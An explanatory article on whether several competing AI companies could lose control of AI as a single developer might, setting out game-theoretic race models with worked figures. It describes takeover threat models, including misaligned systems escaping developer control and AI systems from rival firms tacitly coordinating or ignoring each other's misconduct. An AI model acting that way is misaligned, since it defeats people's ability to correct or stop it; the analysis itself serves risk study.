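# Can competing AI companies lose control of AI as a single actor could?

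## The claim and the terms it needs

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. In the account that long dominated discussion, it begins with a single actor, meaning one developer or one body deciding for all developers, with no competitors. That actor builds a system far more capable than any other, the system turns out to pursue goals its developer did not intend, and no one is strong enough to stop it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls this "AI monotheism" in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), because everything then depends on the goals of one system.

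A different claim is that several independent companies, with no central actor and no agreement among them, could bring about the same state. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes this claim in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay with several stories of human extinction in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". A world with one dominant power is called unipolar, and a world with several is called multipolar. The AI industry is multipolar at present, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. Competition among them may be one of the better protections available if the claim is wrong, but their independence is not a safeguard in itself if the claim is right.

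### Definitions

Official definitions differ on how many systems a loss of control involves. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an international panel of experts, defines it as "one or more" systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. Only the second definition clearly allows for a failure spread over several companies. The report lists three conditions for a loss of control: systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to do so, and deployment in a setting that gives them the opportunity. According to the report, some experts find the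 scenario implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

The same paper distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control lapses.

A *misaligned* system is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts goals that conflict with the intentions of users or society. The narrower definition is more useful for this question because it distinguishes a system that acts against its developer's intentions from one that harms everyone else by carrying them out.

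An *externality* is harm that someone's choice causes to other people. A company that skips a month of safety testing keeps the profit from the earlier release, but people outside the company bear most of the added danger, so the company has too little reason to avoid it.

*Tacit coordination* is matching behaviour that arises without any agreement or message between the parties. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep their prices equal for years because each manager reads the other's sign.

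### Two games

An AI race is a competition in which each developer gains by being earlier or more capable than its rivals. Game theory has two simple models of such a race, and they make different predictions about whether rivals can stop racing.

Both models rest on the *Nash equilibrium*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard definition, which is a choice of strategy by each player such that no player can benefit by changing only its own. The outcome need not be good for the players.

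In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to set out a view it rejects, that states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field. The same payoff structure can describe companies. Each cell gives A's payoff first, and only the ranking of each player's payoffs matters.

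| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races in either case, and B reasons the same way. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

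In an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if and only if the other does too. These payoffs come from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, a player now gets 2 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, racing is still better, yielding 1 rather than 0. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

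The Center on Long-Term Risk also separates two motives for defecting. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting when the other cooperates, and "fear" is the loss it avoids by defecting when the other defects. In the first table, greed is 4 − 3 = 1 and fear is 2 − 0 = 2. In the second, greed is 2 − 3 = −1 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1, so fear is the only reason to race. Convincing evidence that the rival has stopped would be enough to end such a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is still the better choice even with that evidence, so ending the race requires changing the payoffs, for instance with a penalty.

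Which table fits AI depends largely on how much the winner gets. Advocates of racing assume that the first to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because a rival close behind may be able to resist, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They also think racing is far more dangerous than its advocates assume. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff for racing together from 2 each to 1 each. They conclude that racing no longer dominates, but this is true only of strict dominance. On their numbers, racing against a restrained rival gives a developer the same payoff as restraint, and racing against a racer still gives a higher one. The revised game is on the border between the two tables, and a slightly higher payoff for racing alone would make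 it a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Four routes to the same result

In the most familiar route to losing control, each company cuts its testing and safeguards because its rivals do, and each system becomes more likely to fail. A company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to one that does not. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave this warning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while all three worked at OpenAI, and the company repeated it in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the things that can alter the outcome. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought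 the industry could cool the race quite easily, since no developer wants to be responsible for an AI accident like Three Mile Island and the public and regulatory backlash that would follow.

Companies could also fail together without anyone cutting corners. If they train similar systems by similar methods, the same fault can recur in all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even models that look independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that if systems are alike, whether the first advanced one is aligned will largely determine whether later ones are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page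 on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not think any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, the number of companies makes no difference. Experiments are needed to find out how far real models share faults.

A shared fault might still leave several broken systems working at cross purposes. It would be worse if systems from different companies acted together, even without any agreement among the companies or the systems. The essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes growing talk of "coordinated failures", in which all the copies of one company's model turn on people at the same moment. Copies of one model have an obvious basis for acting alike, but models from rival companies would need to communicate or coordinate tacitly.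 Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, suggests that separately built systems could become compatible through trial and error over successive releases, or because they are built similarly, even if their developers see no need for it. He has a benign case in mind, systems that avoid ruinous conflict with each other, but the same mechanisms could in principle produce systems that don't interfere with each other's misconduct. But he also notes that even identical training procedures can yield incompatible decision rules, because training starts from random values.

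The remaining route does not require a misaligned system. Even if every system does what its owner asks, a firm that waits for human approval is slower than one that has automated the decision. Managers therefore hand over one decision after another to keep up, until people no longer control the overall outcome and cannot take the decisions back without falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the catastrophic risks of AI as "gradual aligned AGI takeover". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, also includes gradual change in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The phrase "against human wishes" fits this case somewhat loosely, since every system follows some owner's wishes. Making each system more obedient does not help, because the owners would not have chosen the combined result together.

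### What separateness is worth in numbers

Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of failure, meaning its system turns out misaligned and escapes the developer's control. If there are three developers and their failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the chance that at least one fails is 27.1%. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If a single shared cause produces every failure, the three fail together or not at all, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all three fail are both 10%.

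| Case | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three developers, 10% each, independent | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three developers, 10% each, wholly shared cause | 10% | 10% |
| Three developers, 10% each, partly shared cause | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| Three developers, 20% each, independent | 48.8% | 0.8% |

If one failure is enough for disaster, the first column matters, and three independent developers are nearly three times as dangerous as one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reason this way about superintelligence. They argue that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone, and that a single actor that fails to align its system could bring catastrophe.

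The second column matters if the sound systems can contain the faulty one. Disaster then requires all three to fail, so its chance falls from 10% with one developer to 0.1% with three independent developers. Millidge argues that containment depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a high enough proportion of systems is aligned. To illustrate the second condition, suppose it takes two sound systems to contain one faulty one. Disaster then requires at least two failures, which has a 2.8% chance. That is much higher than 0.1% but still well below the 10% for a single developer.

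The partly shared case deserves more attention than the two extremes. Suppose a common cause has a 5% chance of making all three developers fail, and independent faults raise each developer's total risk to 10%. The chance that all three fail is then about 5%. Although the common cause accounts for only half of each developer's risk, it cuts the benefit of containment from a hundredfold reduction in risk to a twofold one. Cutting corners does less damage to containment. If rivalry doubles each developer's risk to 20% but the failures stay independent, all three fail in only 0.8% of cases. However, the chance that at least one fails rises to almost half, and that is the relevant risk if containment does not work.

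The calculation would also be wrong if faulty systems acted together, since two of them may overpower a sound system that could have contained either one alone. The gradual handover of decisions is not in the table, because none of the systems involved has failed in the sense that the 10% measures.

### The case for several developers

The opposing view is that several developers are safer than one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) puts part of this view in mathematical form. It models a person who consults several AI systems, none of them well aligned with her. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the systems' goals comes close to hers. For example, a doctor might consult medical AIs that each favour both patients' recovery and their own sponsor's drugs. Averaged over all the drug companies, the biases cancel, leaving the doctor's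 own goal. If the condition holds, and a perfectly aligned adviser would lead the person to her best action, she does as well in every Nash equilibrium among the AI providers as she would with that adviser. If she instead tests the systems and picks the best one, she does nearly as well as with that adviser, with no assumption about how information is distributed.

The result depends on the systems' faults differing in the right way, because averaging would not remove a bias that all the systems share. It also covers only systems that give advice, with a human always taking the final action. But it shows that people can get the benefit of an aligned system even if no single company has built one.

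The rest of the case concerns what happens when a system goes wrong. A single actor has only itself to check its work, while rivals have commercial reasons to look for each other's faults and capable systems of their own to detect and resist a rogue one. Millidge compares this to how societies handle crime. Every society contains sociopaths and criminals, but they do not end up running it because other people restrain them. He concedes that competition could weaken alignment over time, but argues that it also gives developers a chance to learn. If one system decides everything, its developer must align it at the first attempt, whereas if there are many, later developers can learn from a bad first system. A company that comes second also loses some market share but survives, so it has less reason to gamble on safety in order to be first.

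*Could a company overpower nations* raises the idea of keeping several AI companies at the same level of capability so that none gains unaccountable power, but it also describes a conflict between this and reducing the risk of AI takeover. If the companies were roughly equal in strength, a rogue system or an ambitious chief executive would have to defeat the other companies before taking over, and those companies would have comparable systems and strong reasons to fight back.

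## The first model of an AI race

In the earliest formal model of an AI race, rough equality between companies is the most dangerous arrangement if they know how close they are, even though such equality may stop any one of them from taking over. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which *AI & Society* published as an article in 2016. The model covers one route to disaster, in which rivalry makes developers cut their safeguards. The developers do not communicate or make agreements, and none of them wants a disaster.

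### The set-up

Armstrong and colleagues model *n* teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

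The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

The number *e* is the teams' *enmity*, or how much each one minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, at which a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

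The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Precautions can lower a team's score by at most 1. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any fully cautious rival, however skilled. If µ is 10, most differences in skill are too large for the less skilled team to overcome by skipping precautions.

A team with no competitors would gain nothing from speed, so it would choose total safety and avoid disaster. All the danger in the model comes from competition, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by giving up enough speed. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny this assumption. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the possibility that a single developer misjudges its own system.

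### When every team knows where it stands

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, and A is more capable by an amount Δ. Let *a* be A's safety level. To win, B must choose a safety level below *a* − Δ, so the most it can get by overtaking is just under *a* − Δ. If B stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*) × *a*. Overtaking is worthwhile if

*a* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *a*, which simplifies to *a* > Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level A can choose without giving B a reason to overtake is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. The probability of disaster is 1 minus this level, so it is 100% if the teams are exactly level.

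Suppose A's capability is 0.8, B's is 0.6 and the enmity, *e*, is 0.5. A's lead, Δ, is 0.2, so A chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. B chooses 0.2, according to the formula (1 − *e*) × Δ/*e*, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later derived for the weaker team's safety. Both scores are then 0.4, and A wins the tie, but it would lose if it took any more precautions. A's expected payoff is 0.4 and B's is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

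As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams would do better if both chose total safety. A would still win because it is more capable, and the payoffs would be 1 for A and 0.5 for B. But B could then win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.8. A knows this and cuts its own precautions first. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might cut safety gradually, each responding to the other with a small reduction.

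### When capabilities are hidden

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. The second case is plausible because, as they noted, AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If a team that knows nothing cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes its AI more likely to fail, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

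The table gives the results for all three cases. Safety cannot exceed 1, and the formulas for average risk hold when µ is too small for any team to reach that limit.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(1 + *e*(*n* − 1))) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |

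Here are some values, using the full formulas where µ is larger.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Know nothing | Know own | Know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are useful only for comparison with one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calibrates a different racing model to published estimates of catastrophe risk.

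### What raises the danger

More teams raise the risk in most cases. When capabilities are public, this is because adding teams shrinks the average gap between the best team and the second best, which is µ/(*n* + 1). When teams know nothing about capabilities, each one suffers from its own corner-cutting only if it wins, and winning becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

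Enmity raises the risk because it increases what a team gains by overtaking. If the enmity in the worked example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, A's safety level would double to 0.8. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which firms still compete but promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. This lowers enmity by making it less bad for a firm to lose. If A and B pledge half, and regard money going to the chosen causes as 40% as bad as disaster, then by their formula the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the risk in the example falls from 60% to 36%.

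A higher µ always lowers the risk, since cutting corners gives less of an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do to raise µ, because it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour research approaches in which cutting corners gives little advantage.

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge in the first row of the second table and more dangerous in the last two. With public knowledge, even a very capable team takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. With private knowledge, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low. Such a team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows.

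This result complicates the case for AI companies being open about their progress. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might do better to keep what they know secret when skill or enmity is high, but they acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The problem may extend to safety warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory deciding whether to report a dangerous capability when the report may affect a competitor's decision to speed up. But openness can help if developers can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms are less able to hold back when each can temporarily hide its latest capabilities.

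### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They wrote about states, but the mathematics is the same for companies. A team's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a number *m*, the "decisiveness" of the race:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

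With a lead of 0.2, the leader's chance of winning is 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10. If *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because competitors have little reason to give up safety for a small lead that barely changes their odds of winning. Decisiveness also largely determines whether openness helps. For the values Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. They associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with the final stages. On this view, openness is a good policy early on but may become a bad one near the end.

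One of the historical examples shows how secrecy can do harm. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is correct.

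### Does the first AI decide everything?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter, which is doubtful when several companies deploy frontier systems at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the overall chance of avoiding disaster depend partly on the loser's safety level, and found that the danger increased. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them, and the loser tends to be the less capable and more reckless side.

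The second part of the assumption is that the first AI is worth an enormous amount to whoever builds it. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt this, enmity is lower and so is the risk. The two corrections change the risk in opposite directions, and nobody has good estimates of either.

A developer may also care much more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause work on superintelligence or race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control would do little harm, the only stable outcome is for both to race, especially when they are nearly level. If they expect more harm, the game can become an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other does. If they expect very great harm, each pauses whatever the other does.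 The leader may also pause while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues attribute the new outcomes partly to letting catastrophe be worse than losing, but catastrophe is already worse than losing in the 2013 model whenever enmity is below 1. The all-or-nothing choice between pausing and racing probably matters more, because it removes the option of cutting safety a little to get just ahead.

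### Choosing more than once

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level only once. A real company could still slow down if it came to believe its next system might be catastrophic. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper from 2022, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let two states choose again in every period. A state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology, one it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. Knowledge grows over time, so a state that waits can later get the same performance more safely.

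This changes the result about close races. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap if enmity is high and the weaker side's technology has a decent chance of success, whereas in the 2013 model with public capabilities, a smaller gap always means more danger. A side that is behind, but not hopelessly behind, will gamble on a system it barely understands because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can compete with a version it understands better. If enmity is lower or the laggard is weaker, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, as in the 2013 model. The same pattern holds with three or more competitors. For some intermediate values, two leaders and one laggard are safer than either a single leader or a three-way tie.

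Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the weaker side holds back if deploying the most powerful version has a little over a 17% chance of causing a disaster on each attempt. If research reduces that chance to a little under 17%, both sides always deploy their most powerful version, and a disaster becomes more likely over the whole race. Further improvements reduce the risk, because by then neither side is holding back. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, and real rivals might settle on a worse one.

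Higher enmity never makes the race safer in Stafford and colleagues' model, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues. But neither side can punish the other for past recklessness or reward past restraint, because Stafford and colleagues consider only strategies that depend on the current state of the race. Other models allow firms to punish and reward past behavior.

### The objection that safety sells

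All these models assume that safety puts a company at a disadvantage in the race. But customers may prefer a system that does what they ask, in which case a careful company could win because of its care. Anthropic provides some evidence for this. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the firm towards Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure. A survey by Menlo Ventures gave Anthropic about a third of the business market, against 25% for OpenAI, though Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and OpenAI disputes the numbers. Claude was also ahead on most coding tests until shortly before then, so it is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's success came from safety.

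The objection can greatly change the 2013 model's results. Suppose customers' preference for reliable systems makes up for half the advantage a team loses by taking precautions, so that the team's score is *c* − *s*/2. In the worked example, A can then raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 without giving B a reason to overtake it, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. If the preference made up for all of the lost advantage, teams would have no reason to cut corners.

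*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the commercial incentive more fully. One company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the costs when it gives bad advice or offends a customer. The firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But the supplier may invest too little, since it does not receive the full benefit of a safer model. Fiercer competition can also reduce safety investment by shrinking the profits that fund it. Tsoy's main model has only one AI supplier, so it cannot show how rival frontier companies would behave, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

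That exclusion is the weakest part of the objection. A bank notices if a chatbot invents account balances, but it has no easy way to tell whether the model would resist correction once it became much more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Customers also give little weight to harm to everyone else when they choose a product. Some precautions, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, make it both safer and more useful to customers, and competition may well encourage them. But competition gives companies much less reason to delay a release for long to run tests whose results customers never see.

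Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made that pressure harder to bear (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). He had previously said that if the company did not compete, it would lose and cease to exist.

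## When profit-seeking rivals stop on their own

Some AI executives have said they would slow down if their rivals did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two companies could do this without an agreement, even if both cared only about profit. In its model, each company watches the other and can stop when the other stops. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint.

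The two firms develop their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Its hazard (the rate at which it occurs, given that it has not yet occurred) depends on the more advanced technology and never falls as that technology advances. Only developing new technology creates risk, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. Neither firm considers harm to other people.

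### Where the race ends

If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing for a moment longer raises all the firm's future profits by a small percentage but carries a small risk of losing them all. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain exceeds that risk. If progress adds 8% a month to its future profits, continuing is worthwhile when the risk is 5% a month, but not once it reaches 8%.

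Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to set two limits on how far the leading technology goes. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were still at zero. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would no longer find it worthwhile to pull ahead. In every equilibrium, the leading technology stops between these limits, as long as a firm's proportional gain from progress doesn't shrink as its rival advances.

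The proof of the upper bound uses backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Suppose firms A and B are level at the upper bound. If A stops for good, B sees this at once. Pulling ahead of a rival that will never move again is not worth the hazard, so B stops too. A can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will give it a tie and no further risk. If A continues, the best it can hope for is to pull ahead while B stands still, and even that is not worth the hazard, so A stops. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each knows that if it stops, all the others will follow.

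The lower bound holds because the last firm still developing has a rival at zero or above, so it has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival is at zero. The two firms also cannot plan to stop together before the upper bound, because each would prefer to let the other stop and then go a little further.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms divide a fixed total profit. If their technologies are at *x* and *y*, the first firm's share has the logit form

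share = exp(0.2*x*) / (exp(0.2*x*) + exp(0.2*y*)).

The number 0.2 is how sensitive profit shares are to technology. Two firms with equal technology get half the profit each, and a lead of 5 gives the leader 73%. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.01*t* after *t* units of development, so it rises steadily from zero.

With these shares, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.2 times its rival's share. If the firms are level, this rate is 0.1, and the hazard reaches 0.1 at *t* = 10, which is the upper bound. If the rival is still at zero, its share shrinks as the firm advances, falling to 26% by *t* = 5.2. The rate is then about 0.052, which equals the hazard, so *t* = 5.2 is the lower bound.

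The probability of disaster by time *t* is 1 − exp(−0.005*t*²), which is about 13% at the lower bound and 39% at the upper bound. With a discount rate of 10%, a firm that intends to stop first does best to wait until *t* = 10, so both firms stop at that time.

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, and small changes in them can change the results a lot. The table adds one case in which profit shares are twice as sensitive and another in which technology also increases total profit. It also shows where a single owner of both firms would stop. Each cell gives the stopping point and the probability of disaster.

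| Assumptions | Single owner | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.2, fixed total profit | 0 (0%) | 5.2 (13%) | 10 (39%) |
| Sensitivity 0.4, fixed total profit | 0 (0%) | 4.9 (11%) | 20 (86%) |
| Sensitivity 0.2, total profit grows at 0.05 | 5 (12%) | 8.2 (29%) | 15 (68%) |

A single owner of both firms gains nothing by moving a fixed profit from one to the other, so in the first two rows it develops nothing. Fudenberg and Koh describe their lower bound as the point where a monopolist would stop, but in this example the firm that stops there is still taking profits from a rival, and a real monopolist would be more cautious. Competition can therefore account for most or all of the danger even in a race that ends on its own.

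Fudenberg and Koh find that when profit shares are very sensitive to technology, there are equilibria in which the two rivals stop at different times, both before reaching the upper bound.

### Slow detection and doubt

The backward induction depends on B seeing A stop at once. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption by letting each firm learn of the other's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the hazard continues, because its rival is still developing. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both stop also exist, so the firms' expectations determine which outcome they reach.

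The delay may have to be very long before racing for ever becomes an equilibrium. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the average delay must exceed 15 units of time, although a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster. Stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much to each firm in this example as racing for ever, so it is worth stopping for even a small chance that the rival will notice in time.

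With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first because the second to stop gains a small lead. They may therefore overshoot the upper bound while they wait. As detection gets faster, this lead becomes less valuable and the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero.

Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop does more damage. The table shows what happens in the same example, with an average delay of 2 units, if each firm might be an irrational type that never stops.

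| Belief that the rival is rational | Behaviour of rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They never stop |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or never |
| Above about 17% | They can stop at once, and there is a limit on the chance that two of them race for ever |

That limit is about 4% at a belief of 50%. The thresholds are low because stopping together is worth much more than racing.

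However, the restraint of rational firms does not prevent the disaster if even one other firm never stops. If firms correctly believe that each has a 17% chance of being rational, the chance that both are rational is only about 3%. Even if each has a 50% chance, the chance that both are rational is only 25%. In this model, rational firms may also race because they suspect that their competitor is irrational.

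Faster detection can make restraint harder before it makes it easier. This is because rational firms can coordinate in two ways:

- **Stopping together.** Both firms stop at an expected time without waiting for proof that the other has stopped. The temptation is to keep racing until the proof arrives, and faster detection makes this cheaper because the proof arrives sooner.
- **Stopping first.** One firm stops and hopes that the other will follow. Faster detection makes this safer because a rational rival will follow sooner.

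Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units, the firms can stop together. Between 2.3 and 0.6 units, waiting for proof is too tempting and stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If the firms trust each other very little, shortening the delay modestly through better monitoring could therefore make matters worse, though shortening it enough would help.

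### Pausing until safety catches up

*Racing to Ruin* treats stopping as permanent, which is unrealistic for an AI company. If a firm could start again, the upper bound would no longer hold. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of resuming could keep a race going past that bound, but could also persuade firms to stop much earlier.

Their other model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than firms can develop AI at full speed. There is a hazard only while the more capable firm is above the level that safety research can handle. Pausing above that level doesn't remove the hazard, because existing systems are still dangerous. Firms can race at full speed, pause, or keep pace with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

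Suppose for simplicity that the hazard is constant above the safe level and that safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to the growth of its profits, and each unit of its rival's subtracts 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time, and their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing, so neither would gain from an agreement to pace.

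A firm that holds back alone while its rival continues loses more profit growth, 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the hazard is above 1, a firm with a small lead gains by holding back for a while even if its rival always races. This gives three regions.

| Hazard above the safe level | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

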